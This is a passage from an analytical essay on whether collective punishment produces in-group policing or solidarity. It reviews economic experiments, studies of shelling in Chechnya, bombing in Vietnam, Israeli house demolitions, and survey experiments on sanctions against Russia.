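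Most participants called collective sanctions unfair, and Chapkovski thinks this explains why the sanctions didn't work better. Players who rated their regime as fairer did contribute more, but they rated it after the game, when those in cooperative groups had less reason to object. He also describes an experiment by Fatas, Morales and Ubeda in which a group that contributed too little could lose a randomly chosen member, who got no share of the pot. Participants thought that procedure was unfair too, yet they cooperated significantly more.

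### Groups that vote for their own penalty

Collective penalties did better when players could adopt them in advance. Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, put 316 people into groups of four for 50 rounds. In each round, a player had 20 tokens and could contribute all of them or none, and every contribution paid 10 tokens to each of the four. Players saw exactly how much the group had contributed, but the signal showing who had contributed was wrong 40 percent of the time. A player who knew that one person had free-ridden could easily blame the wrong person.

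| Treatment | People | Share contributing in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 32 | 34% |
| Players punish individuals afterwards | 48 | 29% |
| One player decides afterwards whether to punish everyone | 52 | 30% |
| Players commit in advance to punishing individuals | 92 | 50% |
| One player decides in advance whether everyone will pay if anyone free-rides | 92 | 62–66% |

The last row gives a range because two analyses in the paper produce slightly different figures. In both collective treatments, each of the four players stated a choice, and the computer applied one of these choices at random. A collective penalty cost every member 20 tokens.

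Groups that adopt a penalty may already be more cooperative than groups that don't. Duell and colleagues found that members who had contributed more were more likely to vote for the penalty. The random pick lets them separate this difference from the effect of the penalty itself, because among groups with the same number of votes in favour, only chance decided whether the penalty applied.

| Votes for the penalty, out of four | Contributing when it applied | Contributing when it did not |
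|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 43% |
| 3 | 92% | 56% |

The difference could easily be due to chance where only one member had voted for the penalty, but not where two or three had. A penalty that one member forced on three others also seems to have left the group slightly poorer, because people still free-rode and everyone then paid the penalty. This difference may also be due to chance.

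A player who free-rode gained 10 tokens but lost 20 if the penalty applied. If the other three contributed, he did better by contributing too. If any of them free-rode, everyone paid the penalty whatever he did, and contributing only cost him another 10 tokens. He should therefore have contributed if he thought it more likely than not that all three others would. If they decided independently, each had to be at least 79 percent likely to contribute. A vote for the penalty may have helped by giving everyone a reason to expect the others to contribute.

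The advance rule also guaranteed that a group in which all four players contributed would not be penalized. When one player decided afterwards, the others had no such guarantee, and they couldn't count on him to punish free riding because he would have to pay the penalty too. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 30 percent and 62 percent or more. The advantage of committing to a collective penalty over committing to individual ones is less certain, because the difference was smaller and the estimate imprecise.

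Players could not single out a free rider under the collective penalty. They restrained one another only by voting for a rule that bound them all, which is a limited form of in-group policing.

### Lies that nobody can trace

In 2026 a series of experiments on lying gave more favourable results for collective punishment. *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, in the European Journal of Personality, reports the largest set, six preregistered studies with 11,020 people in Denmark, Britain and the United States (co-author Schild describes the paper in a blog post, *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*). Four of the studies used the Mind Game, in which players privately write down a number, see a random number on the screen, and earn money if they say the two match.

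Researchers can't tell whether a particular player is lying, but they can estimate how many are. Suppose there are ten possible numbers, so one player in ten should see a match. If 46 percent claim one, then 40 percent of those without a match must have lied. Schild reports that the threat of collective punishment reduced dishonesty by roughly 40 percent. In this example, that would reduce the share of players without a match who lie from 40 to 24 percent, and the share of all players who claim a match from 46 to about 32 percent.

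Players couldn't know who had lied, so they couldn't stop or punish a liar. The whole reduction in lying came from people changing their own conduct, not from policing each other. Some may have feared losing money themselves, and others may have wanted to spare the other players. People who scored high on the personality trait emotionality reduced their lying more than others did. Schild suggests that they may be more sensitive to harm to others or more worried about bad outcomes, though this comes from an exploratory analysis.

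Players may also have become more honest because they learned from the threat that lying was wrong. Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues, in *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, tested this with 1,556 online players of the Mind Game. One group faced no punishment. In the second, everyone faced a penalty if the group's dishonesty exceeded a limit, but the penalty was smaller than a liar's gain. The third was only told that dishonesty should stay below the same limit. The penalty reduced lying, but the message alone reduced it more. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a penalty can weaken the accompanying message, perhaps because people start to calculate whether lying is still profitable. If so, some of the success of collective punishment in such games may come from stating a rule, which can be done without punishing anyone.

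Those experiments did not compare group punishment with individual punishment, since nobody could identify a liar. *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a tax game that 702 people in Britain played online for five rounds. Some faced a 30 percent chance of an audit, and a player caught cheating lost money either alone or together with his group of three. The risk of punishment raised honest reporting by 14.2 percentage points, and group punishment raised it by 5.6 points more than individual punishment did. The difference is small (0.13 standard deviations), but it contradicts the usual economic prediction that people care only about their own penalty. According to Aarhus University's summary, *Punishing the whole group—not just the individual*, players couldn't communicate, so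 they couldn't talk each other out of cheating. The summary suggests that they cared about what happened to their group.

### A threat that increased lying

An experiment in Israel had the opposite result, even though its participants knew each other. In *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, 49 economics students each rolled a die in private and reported the number, for a promised 10 shekels (about $3) per dot. Honest reports should average about 3.5, but theirs averaged 4.18. The experimenters told the students that many of them had cheated, then cancelled the payment and asked them to roll again. If the new average exceeded 3.5, every student except those who reported a 1 would lose the difference.

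The average rose to 5.02, and the share of students reporting a six rose from 30 to 55 percent. In another class of 57 students, who heard the same accusation but no threat, the average hardly changed (4.21, then 4.35).

The design of the fine helps to explain this. A student who added one dot to his report gained 10 shekels and raised everybody's fine, including his own, by only about 0.2 shekels. An honest student paid for his classmates' lies and could recover the money only by lying as well. The students also had little assurance that honesty would spare them the fine. Even if all 49 had told the truth, their average would have exceeded 3.5 half the time by luck, and the experimenters would then have fined most of them.

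But the evidence is thin. Only one class faced the threat, and the experimenters tested the other class five months later instead of assigning students to the two conditions at random. One outspoken cynic could have influenced the whole class. Still, the result suggests that knowing each other isn't enough to make people spare each other when a badly designed penalty rewards offending.

### A punisher with interests of his own

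In most of these experiments the penalty followed a fixed rule, so players had little reason to wonder whether the punisher was hostile to them. Eric Dickson of New York University ran an experiment that gave them a reason to wonder, which he reported in an unpublished 2007 paper. As Chapkovski describes it, Dickson put people in groups of five for a public goods game and randomly made one member of each group an authority who could punish the others collectively. In some treatments the authority earned more when the others contributed to the pot, while in another the authority's interests were opposed to theirs.

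When the authority's and the players' interests were aligned, collective punishment raised contributions slightly and briefly. Published accounts differ about what happened when those interests were opposed. Chapkovski reports a "strictly negative effect", which suggests that contributions fell. According to *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, the authority wanted lower contributions, but punishment provoked the players into contributing more. The two accounts are consistent if Chapkovski meant that the effect was bad for the authority.

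If players did contribute more, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to a solidarity response, because players would have kept helping one another despite being punished for it. The same penalty would then have made them slightly obedient to a punisher who shared the group's interests and defiant toward one who didn't, much as we would expect from Baliga and Sjöström's model.

### Why the results differ

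Some of the disagreement between these studies arises because they made different comparisons, so their findings could both be true. Chapkovski found collective fines about as good as individual ones when players couldn't punish each other. Schild found collective fines much better than no fines, and about as effective as individual punishment had been in other studies.

Incentives explain some of the rest. Players in Duell and colleagues' game earned more by obeying if the others obeyed too, and contributions rose. In the Israeli experiment, players never earned more by obeying, and lying increased. But incentives can't explain why players in the Mind Game lied less under a penalty too small to make lying unprofitable, or why people in the tax game responded more to a fine on their group than to a fine on themselves.

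When Duell and colleagues gave players more accurate signals about who had contributed, punishing individuals was enough to prevent free riding. Collective penalties were most useful when even the members didn't know who had offended. This complicates the argument that members should face punishment because they know the culprit. Members who know him and can punish him safely may not need a collective penalty, and when they don't know him, the penalty has to work mainly by making people restrain themselves.

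In Chapkovski's game, cooperation depended more on whether players could punish each other than on whether fines were individual or collective. Peer punishment raised average contributions by about 3 tokens under individual fines and 2 under collective ones. This doesn't support the idea that collective fines make peer punishment more effective, but there were too few groups to rule it out.

Who imposes the penalty probably matters too, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. In Duell and colleagues' experiment, a group member made the decision under both the successful and the unsuccessful penalty. The main difference was that the successful one was automatic and announced beforehand. The experiment did not test the same automatic penalty with an outsider in charge. The vote counts suggest that a penalty works better when most members want it, but the members who wanted it were already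 more cooperative.

### Small stakes and strangers

A fine in Chapkovski's experiment cost a student 35 cents, and students took home $22 on average. People may accept such a fine because it isn't worth getting angry about. They might also ignore the threat of a small fine but take a threat to their food or freedom seriously. Small stakes could therefore hide both solidarity and members' policing of each other, so we can't simply extrapolate from these results to harsher punishments.

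Most players were also strangers who would never need each other's help. They had no relatives to protect and no shared history with the punisher. But they lacked most of the ways neighbours control one another, such as gossip, advice and the threat of losing a friend. A village might therefore police its members better than an online group does, or protect them more fiercely.

Players in the Mind Game also had few ways to respond. They could lie or tell the truth, but they couldn't hide someone else's lie or attack the experimenter. According to *Punishment*, a review of research on punishment in general, most studies that link the option to punish with more cooperation prevent the people punished from retaliating. The review also cites an analysis of 18 societies in which punishment raised cooperation more in wealthier, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. That analysis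 found signs that journals favour studies in which punishment works, so published results may overstate its effect.

There are few studies of collective punishment. *Understanding collective punishment*, a systematic review in social psychology, covers 47 studies from 24 articles, including some on why outsiders punish groups. To separate policing from solidarity, an experiment would have to let members identify an offender and then choose whether to punish him, hide him or join him against the punisher. None of the experiments described here offered all three choices, though villagers in a civil war often have them.

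## Indiscriminate violence and insurgent attacks

When a government shells or bombs a whole village, researchers can rarely see whether the villagers restrain the fighters among them, hide them, join them or leave. Instead, researchers mostly track whether insurgent attacks rise or fall.

Most researchers have concluded that insurgent violence rises after indiscriminate state violence. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, cites a review that lists at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which a state's collective violence provoked more violence from insurgents. But he doubts that such cases prove much. One of his examples is Liakhovo, a village in German-occupied Russia that German soldiers razed after partisans destroyed one of their convoys. Existing partisan bands in the region then split in two because German violence had made it too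 dangerous to gather in large groups. The number of bands rose from 39 to 74, which could be mistaken for evidence that the reprisal had backfired. To measure the reprisal's effect, a researcher would need to compare Liakhovo with a similar village that the Germans had spared, over the same months.

### Shelled and unshelled villages in Chechnya

Lyall made this kind of comparison in Chechnya, where Russia's second war against separatist and Islamist rebels began in 1999. By the spring of 2000 the rebels had given up open battle for ambushes and mines, and most fought in small groups based in particular villages. Between June 2000 and December 2005, Russian artillery at two bases, Shali and Khankala, hit populated places in 159 strikes that Lyall could locate. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. Of the 147 settlements within range, 73 had at least one strike and 74 had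 none.

For each strike, Lyall looked for an unshelled village that resembled the shelled one in eight ways, including population, poverty, altitude, the presence of a Russian garrison and the rebel commander who dominated the district. He also matched villages on the number of rebel attacks and Russian search operations in the previous 90 days. For example, the Russians shelled Sharo-Argun, a poor mountain village of 540 people, on 5 June 2005. Lyall paired it with Guni, an equally poor village of 710 people in the same commander's territory. Neither village had a garrison, and there had been no attacks or searches in either during the previous 90 days.

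He then counted rebel attacks in both villages of each pair for the next 90 days.

| Average rebel attacks per village | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages, which is 24 percent of their earlier level. Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 28 to 136. The fall is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Strikes that killed or wounded people were also followed by fewer attacks, although anger at the Russians should have led to more.

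### Whether the shelling was random

If the Russians had tended to shell villages where rebel activity was about to decline anyway, Lyall would have wrongly attributed the decline to the shelling. He argued that the gunners mostly didn't choose which villages to hit. Gunners at Shali, who carried out 71 percent of the strikes, practised what soldiers call harassment and interdiction. They fired at irregular times, without any sign of the enemy, to make travel dangerous for rebels. He attributed most of the strikes from Khankala to accidents and drunken soldiers, some of whom Russian prosecutors charged.

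The pattern of strikes gives him some support. They fell about equally often on every day of the week. None of the eight characteristics he measured before the shelling, such as altitude or poverty, was much better than chance at predicting which villages would be shelled.

This kind of fire may not be truly random, according to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Gunners can fire at random times and still aim at a valley where they expect to find rebels. According to CACI Analyst (2016), a journal on Central Asia and the Caucasus, the Russian military in this war targeted villages and neighbourhoods from which rebels had attacked its units. If artillery crews did the same, some of the shelling was retaliation.

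Siroky and Dzutsati (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, found that Russia's indiscriminate violence in the North Caucasus from 2000 to 2011 was more common in heavily forested districts and in districts where one local ethnic group predominated. They think Russian forces had trouble getting information there, because trees hide fighters from satellites and close-knit communities can detect and punish informers. Lyall did not match on forest cover, which could affect both where the Russians aimed and how the rebels fought. However, Siroky and Dzutsati compared whole districts across several republics, so their pattern could hold even if gunners at Shali fired haphazardly at the villages within their range.

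Lyall himself became more cautious. An earlier version of *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, subtitled *Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, called the strikes random. In the published article, Lyall accepted that the Russians might have known things about particular villages, so he matched on earlier attacks and searches. Matching accounts for what the Russians knew only if it showed up in those earlier events. It would not account for an informer's report that a rebel group was about to leave a village, for example.

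### Why attacks might have fallen

Lyall suggests two ways in which shelling could reduce attacks. Heavy violence can cut rebels off from food, taxes, recruits and safe routes. Even light violence can turn villagers against the rebels if they blame the rebels for provoking the shelling. In his examples from other wars, villagers in Vietnam and Sudan petitioned rebels to stop fighting, whole villages in Algeria went over to the government, and people in Guatemala, Kenya and Mozambique formed civil-defence groups to protect their villages from insurgents. These actions were in-group policing where the fighters came from the same community.

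But Lyall has no data showing that Chechen villagers did any of these things. He counted attacks, and he acknowledges that fully testing his theory would require details about who joined the rebels and who moved away, which don't exist for Chechnya.

His method is also in tension with this explanation. The more random the shelling was, the better his comparison is, but the less villagers could gain by restraining anyone, because gunners firing at random would have been just as likely to hit a village that had expelled its fighters. Villagers might still have believed that restraint would protect them, but some clearly didn't. One village leader said of the gunners that "they fire every time they get drunk", and villagers often petitioned the Russian authorities to stop the shelling.

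The shelling may instead have reduced attacks by making it harder for the rebels to operate. It was meant to make movement dangerous, and it left so many unexploded shells in the forests around Shali that humanitarian organisations had to send firewood to four heavily wooded districts. Fighters who couldn't travel safely would have attacked less often whether or not their neighbours objected. Deaths among the fighters probably explain less of the fall in attacks, since the average strike killed fewer than two people.

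Some villagers may also have fled and taken fighters with them. Lyall's population figures date from the spring of 2000, before the shelling began, so they can't show who left afterwards. He did check whether rebels had moved their attacks to neighbouring villages. In villages within 5 kilometres of a shelled one, attacks fell from 1.55 to 1.43, while near the matched villages they fell from 1.72 to 1.62. These falls are almost the same, so there is no sign that attacks shifted over short distances. Fighters could still have gone further away or waited.

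### Revenge after the ninety days

Souleimanov and Siroky (2016), in *Random or Retributive?*, argue that Chechens both united and restrained each other. Using ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005, they distinguished random violence from retributive violence, which is carried out in response to a particular attack. In their account, both kinds led to more insurgent activity, but at different times and in different places.

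| Violence against a village | Where the response came | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| Random | In the same area | At least six months later |
| Retributive | In other areas | At least nine months later |

People whose village had suffered retribution expected more of it if they attacked Russians nearby, so they went elsewhere to fight. Where the violence had been random, people did not expect the Russians to retaliate, so they had no such reason to go elsewhere.

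If this is right, Lyall's 90-day count ends before either response begins, and looking only at villages within 5 kilometres would miss attacks in other parts of Chechnya. The average strike reduced attacks by about half an attack, so one extra attack later on for every two strikes would cancel the effect he found.

Lyall had considered that revenge might come slowly. He expected Chechen custom to demand immediate retaliation, and found that rebels were most likely to make their first attack within two weeks of a strike. He found no first attacks after about 75 days. But this test covers only first attacks, so it could miss later revenge. If a village's rebels attacked in the first week and avengers joined them seven months later, the village would look like one where revenge came quickly or not at all.

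The ethnographic evidence has a different weakness. Lyall points out that it rarely includes people who considered joining an insurgent group and decided against it. Souleimanov and Aliyev (2015), in *Blood Revenge and Violent Mobilization*, interviewed participants and witnesses from both Chechen wars and report that a desire to avenge dead or injured relatives drove many Chechens to join insurgent groups. Such interviews can establish that some people took revenge a year later, but not whether they outnumbered those the shelling frightened into staying at home.

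The two studies can therefore both be right. Attacks may have fallen in shelled villages for three months and risen later, and the total effect is unknown. The retributive cases are more discouraging for anyone who hopes that collective punishment will produce policing. In those cases, fighters cared enough about their neighbours to stop attacking near home, but they kept fighting elsewhere. CACI Analyst similarly reports that the strategy seemed effective at first because many Chechens attacked Russian forces in distant areas to protect their own villages. A Russian commander who looked only at the punished village could easily have mistaken this for restraint.

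### Bombing in Vietnam

The strongest evidence that indiscriminate violence backfires comes from the way the United States rounded security scores during the Vietnam War. It rated the security of South Vietnamese hamlets by combining the answers to 169 questions into a score between 1 and 5. A computer calculated the exact score but printed only the nearest whole number, and air force planners used that number as one of several guides to where to bomb. A hamlet that scored 2.49 was therefore rated 2 and one that scored 2.51 was rated 3, though their security was almost the same.

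Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compared hamlets just below and just above these rounding points. The two groups had been similar before the scores came out, but those just below were more likely to be bombed afterward, so Dell and Querubin could estimate the effect of the extra bombing. The table gives their estimates for a change from no bombing to the average amount.

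| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political branch is active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The government collects taxes | −25 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |
| Residents take part in non-communist civic organisations | −13 |

On average, 38 percent of observations in the sample had a guerrilla squad, so an increase of 27 points is very large.

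The comparison assumes that the rounded score affected hamlets only through bombing. If officials had also withdrawn teachers or soldiers from hamlets with a lower printed score, those withdrawals could explain part of the result. Dell and Querubin found no evidence that anyone used the score systematically for other purposes. They also found no effects during a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them. This makes their comparison more convincing than Lyall's, although it applies only to hamlets near the rounding points.

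The guerrilla squads in bombed villages consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so Viet Cong troops arriving from elsewhere can't explain their growth. Few residents left, and at least some must have become more active on the Viet Cong's side. The bombing had little effect on nearby villages, and that effect went in the same direction, so they don't seem to have learned from it to keep the Viet Cong out.

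It's harder to say why. One soldier from North Vietnam said he went south to fight because an American bomb had killed the woman he was going to marry. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, interviewed about 2,400 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors during the war. Volunteers were more likely than forced draftees to report grievances against the government and to have been poor. Bombing could create volunteers by killing people's relatives, which gave them a grievance, or by destroying their farms, which made them poor. But because the Viet Cong also drafted people by force, a new guerrilla squad isn't proof of solidarity. If bombing drove out the tax collector and closed the school, the Viet Cong may have found it easier to conscript the people who remained.

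American commanders wanted villagers to police the guerrillas. One leaflet showed a flattened village and warned readers that theirs would look the same if they supported the Viet Cong. Another told them to protect themselves by asking the Viet Cong to leave. Villages that complied were supposed to be safe, but two of the conditions for policing were missing. Unarmed villagers had no obvious way to expel armed men, and they had little assurance that the bombing would stop if they tried. Planes dropped the leaflets from so high that they could drift for kilometres, so a village might receive a warning meant for somewhere else. Half the bombs from one common aircraft, the F-105, landed more than 447 feet from the target. Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its score the next quarter and made further bombing more likely.

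Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower in one region, while the Marines in the other placed small units in villages and paid for schools, roads and clinics. Hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks and were less likely to have a Viet Cong presence, and people in the Marines' region had a better opinion of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The Army and the Marines differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the rounding comparison, but the results are consistent.

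An earlier study by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) also found that bombing helped the Viet Cong. As Dell and Querubin describe it, the study examined bombing in September 1969 and found that it increased an index of Viet Cong activity between September and November. Because American planes bombed places where the Viet Cong were already active, the three researchers used the index for July and August to predict where bombs would fall in September, and then estimated the effect of that predicted bombing. This works only if Viet Cong activity in the summer affected activity in the autumn through bombing alone. Dell and Querubin think that unlikely, and they are surely right, because guerrillas who were strong in a hamlet in July would probably still be there in October if no bomb had fallen. The study therefore adds little independent support for Dell and Querubin's conclusion.

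### Civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan

*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) reports that Condra and Shapiro (2012) studied civilian deaths in Iraq between 2004 and 2009 and found that violence increased after coalition forces killed civilians. These deaths were mostly side effects of military operations rather than penalties for anything the civilians or their neighbours had done. The finding is evidence of how people react to harm, but it doesn't test whether they would restrain each other to avoid a threatened punishment.

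Siroky and Dzutsati draw on the same research for an explanation based on information. Soldiers need civilians to tell them where insurgents are, and civilians cooperate less after soldiers kill other civilians. If so, attacks can increase without any new recruits, because the existing fighters are harder to catch. Counts of attacks can't show whether people who stop talking to soldiers are protecting the insurgents or merely avoiding the soldiers.

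The results for Iraq are not entirely consistent. An earlier paper by Condra and others (2010) looked at longer periods, from six weeks to six months. Dell and Querubin report that the paper found an increase in insurgent violence after civilian deaths in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq. Both findings could be true if the Iraqi reaction was quick and brief.

Who does the harm also seems to matter. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Afghanistan by Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), which found that people harmed by US-backed government forces became more favourable to the Taliban and less favourable to the government. Harm by the Taliban did not produce a matching shift towards the government. Villagers may forgive a group they regard as their own for harm they would not forgive from an outsider, so a foreign punisher may have less room for mistakes.

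### House demolitions in the West Bank and Gaza

Benmelech and colleagues studied house demolitions, which are closer to deliberate collective punishment than stray shells or collateral deaths are. During the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, the Israeli army demolished the homes of suicide attackers and of other people suspected or convicted of involvement in attacks. It relied on an emergency regulation that the British authorities in Palestine had introduced in 1945. Suicide attackers can't be punished after an attack, so the army hoped to deter them by threatening people they cared about.

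The army also demolished houses because of their location, clearing those along the Egyptian border and near Israeli settlements, army posts and roads, regardless of who lived in them. Benmelech and colleagues call these demolitions precautionary, and the first kind punitive.

The study classifies punitive demolitions as selective, because the army chose each house for its link to a known offender. But the 628 houses in the data had about 4,070 residents, or between six and seven each, and most of them were not the offender. Under the definitions used here, demolishing a family's home for a son's attack is collective punishment of a very small group. Precautionary demolition is indiscriminate, but it isn't really punishment, since the army was not responding to anything the residents or their neighbours had done. The study therefore compares harm that a family could hope to avoid by its conduct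 with harm that it could not.

The researchers counted the suicide attackers who came from each of 16 districts in each month from October 2000 to December 2005, 150 attackers in all. To test whether a district produced fewer attackers in the month after the army had demolished more houses there, they compared each district with itself over time and allowed for changes from year to year. A simple comparison between districts would make demolitions seem to increase the number of attackers, because violent districts had both more attackers and more demolitions.

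| | Punitive demolitions | Precautionary demolitions |
|---|---|---|
| Houses in the data | 628 (2000–05) | 1,172 (2004–05) |
| Change in attackers for one more house | −5.9% | +5.1% |
| Change in attackers for a typical increase in demolitions | −11.7% | +48.7% |

Per house, the two effects are about the same size and in opposite directions. Precautionary demolitions look about four times as powerful in the last row because the "typical increase", one standard deviation, is about two houses in the first column and eight in the second.

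The estimate for precautionary demolitions is much less secure. It leaves out Rafah, on the Egyptian border, where the army demolished more than half of the houses. With Rafah included, the effect of one more house falls to about 1.8 percent and could easily be due to chance. The effect is also not statistically significant when the researchers analyze towns and villages instead of districts. There were also only 28 suicide attackers in 2004 and 2005, the two years this part of the study covers.

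Punitive demolitions had a more reliable effect, which was clear in the first month and then faded. Demolitions in one district had no detectable effect on the others. This is odd if families were responding to the policy, because they faced the same threat to their homes in later months and in other districts. Seeing a demolished house nearby may have frightened people for a while, or the soldiers who came to demolish it may have disrupted the local militants.

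The researchers favour deterrence over disruption as the explanation for the fall in attacks. They excluded house demolitions carried out in direct retaliation within a month of a suicide attack, because the army was most likely to be taking other measures then. The effect became only slightly smaller. But they had no record of where the army was making arrests, and soldiers had to control an area, and often put it under curfew, before they could demolish a house in a Palestinian town. Arrests during the same operations could still explain some of the fall.

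### What the families did

If the policy did deter attackers, some families may have helped. Israeli officials described relatives who contacted the army to stop an attack and save their house. Udi Shani, a general who led an official review of the policy, told The New Republic that most of the military and security staff supported demolitions because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. His committee opposed the policy anyway, partly for moral and public relations reasons.

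These accounts are the most direct evidence of in-group policing in any of these conflicts. A family is small and its members know one another. A father who reports his son may also save both the house and the son's life, so reporting is easier for him than for a villager whose neighbour faces execution. But the accounts come from officials who supported the policy, and the army admitted that it couldn't know how many attackers the policy had deterred. Even a fall in the number of attackers wouldn't show that families had restrained their sons, because a young man might have given up his plan to spare his parents, without their ever learning of it.

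The benefit was small compared with the number of people who lost their homes. The researchers' estimate implies that, at the average rate of attacks over the whole period, the army had to demolish roughly 115 houses to prevent one attacker from setting out in the following month. At the rate for 2002, the worst year, it had to demolish about 55 houses, with some 360 residents. These figures are rough, and would be lower in the most violent districts. They also exclude other kinds of attack, which the researchers could not trace to a district and which demolitions might have increased.

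Benmelech and colleagues' results for curfews are relevant to Tanjong Malim. Each extra day of curfew in a district was associated with about 6 percent more suicide attackers from that district in the following month. They see this as further evidence that indiscriminate measures backfire. But the army may have imposed curfews where it expected trouble, in which case some of the attackers would have come anyway. Targeted killings, which look like the most selective measure, had no clear effect on suicide attacks, so selectivity alone doesn't explain which measures worked.

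### The scale of the violence and the strength of the rebels

Very heavy violence can suppress an insurgency. When bombing failed to end the war in Vietnam quickly, American commanders argued that they hadn't used enough. Lyall describes Dinh Tuong province in South Vietnam, where massive shelling emptied the countryside and broke up the Viet Cong's support networks. One insurgent recalled that people hated the Americans but were also frightened, so they moved to government camps. Concentration camps and free-fire zones served a similar purpose in other wars. Attacks fall in these cases because the people who might have fed or restrained the rebels are gone, so the decline reflects neither policing nor solidarity. This approach requires a government to destroy communities whose cooperation it might otherwise want.

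Scale doesn't explain why shelling reduced attacks in Chechnya while bombing increased them in Vietnam. If more violence worked better, the bombing should have reduced attacks more than the shelling did, because the Chechen strikes were small and the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam.

The strength of the rebels may be a better explanation. Kalyvas and Kocher expect indiscriminate violence to help rebels only where they can protect the people who turn to them. The Viet Cong had a political organisation in many villages and the backing of North Vietnam. The Chechen rebels shrank from an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 fighters at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 in 2005, so frightened Chechens had much less reason to expect protection from them. But the two wars differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't test this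 explanation.

The studies also measured different things. In Vietnam, bombing increased the presence of guerrilla squads by 27 points but attacks by only 9. Lyall had no count of recruits and assumed that a larger rebel group would carry out more attacks. If shelling made movement dangerous, a Chechen village could have produced more rebels but fewer attacks, and his figures would show only the fall in attacks.

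## Economic sanctions and support for the punished government

Researchers who studied Chechnya and Vietnam mostly had to infer what villagers thought from what fighters did. Economic sanctions also hurt whole populations, but in many sanctioned countries researchers can use surveys or votes to learn more directly how people feel about the punisher and about the leaders who brought the punishment on them.

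Sanctions differ from a curfew or a fine on a tithing because the offender is the government. They punish ordinary people for a decision those people didn't make and often can't reverse. Russians who disapproved of the annexation of Crimea couldn't hand over their president the way a tithing could hand over a thief. Voters in a democracy can at least remove a government. Under a dictatorship, people would have to protest openly to restrain the dictator, who commands the police. He often also controls television, which he can use to tell people whom to blame.

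Comprehensive sanctions penalise a whole economy, while targeted sanctions penalise named people, firms or sectors. The two can overlap, because sanctions on a few large banks can raise borrowing costs for every firm in the country. A rally effect is a rise in support for a government because outsiders threaten or punish the country. Galtung thought he saw one among white Rhodesians, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model, suspicion of the punisher can produce one. A rally effect is a mild solidarity response, since telling an interviewer that you approve of the president takes much less commitment than hiding a fugitive.

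### Reminding Russians of the sanctions

Vladimir Putin's approval rating rose from 65 percent in February 2014 to 80 percent in April, as Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi (2024) note in *To Russia with Love?*. Western sanctions may have rallied Russians behind him, but so may the takeover of Crimea, and the two happened too close together to tell from the timing which made him more popular. Pro-Russian gunmen seized key buildings in Crimea on 28 February, the United States announced sanctions on 6 March, and Russia annexed the peninsula later that month.

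Frye (2017), in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?*, tried to separate them with two surveys, of 2,000 Russians in November 2016 and 1,600 in January 2017. Respondents rated their support for Russia's leadership from 1 to 5. Before the rating, interviewers reminded some respondents, chosen at random, that the United States or the European Union (EU) had imposed sanctions since 2014. In January they told another group that the United States had imposed sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea.

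| Reminder | Support for Russia's leaders, November 2016 | Support for Russia's leaders, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| US sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| EU sanctions | 3.46 | not reported |
| US sanctions over Crimea | not tested | 3.95 |

Reminders of the sanctions alone made no clear difference to support in either survey. Mentioning Crimea as well raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale compared with no reminder, and by 0.24 points compared with a reminder of US sanctions alone. (The first figure is incorrectly given in Frye's brief as "36 percentage points".) Frye concluded that Russians were rallying around the annexation, which was extremely popular, and not in response to the sanctions.

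Reminding Russians of the sanctions lowered their support for the United States from 2.10 to 1.92 in November, and by 0.20 points in January according to the Columbia Center on Global Energy Policy. But the reminders divided people more than they united them. Frye later wrote for the Kennan Institute that the drop occurred among Putin's supporters. Respondents who were already sceptical of Putin, or who had recently had money problems, instead lowered their support for the Russian government.

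In January, one group heard that Donald Trump would probably weaken the sanctions. Its support for the United States was 0.31 points higher than among people who had heard nothing. This suggests that resentment may fade once people expect the punishment to end, although some respondents may have been reacting to Trump himself.

Frye randomly assigned the reminders that people heard in the 2016 and 2017 experiment, so the reminders must have caused any reliable differences between the groups. But the experiment tested only the effect of hearing about sanctions. Russians had lived with them for more than two years by then, and anyone who had rallied behind the government in 2014 would have supported it with or without a reminder. The experiment shows that thinking about the sanctions didn't increase support for the government at that time, but it can't rule out an earlier rally.

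Alexseev and Hale (2020), in *Crimea come what may*, come closer to testing whether sanctions rally people around their government, because they combined an experiment with surveys from before and after the sanctions began. They found no broad rally. Putin lost some support because of the sanctions, but very little compared with what he gained from annexing Crimea. However, better-off Russians, who had been more likely than others to oppose the government, were more likely to support it after the sanctions.

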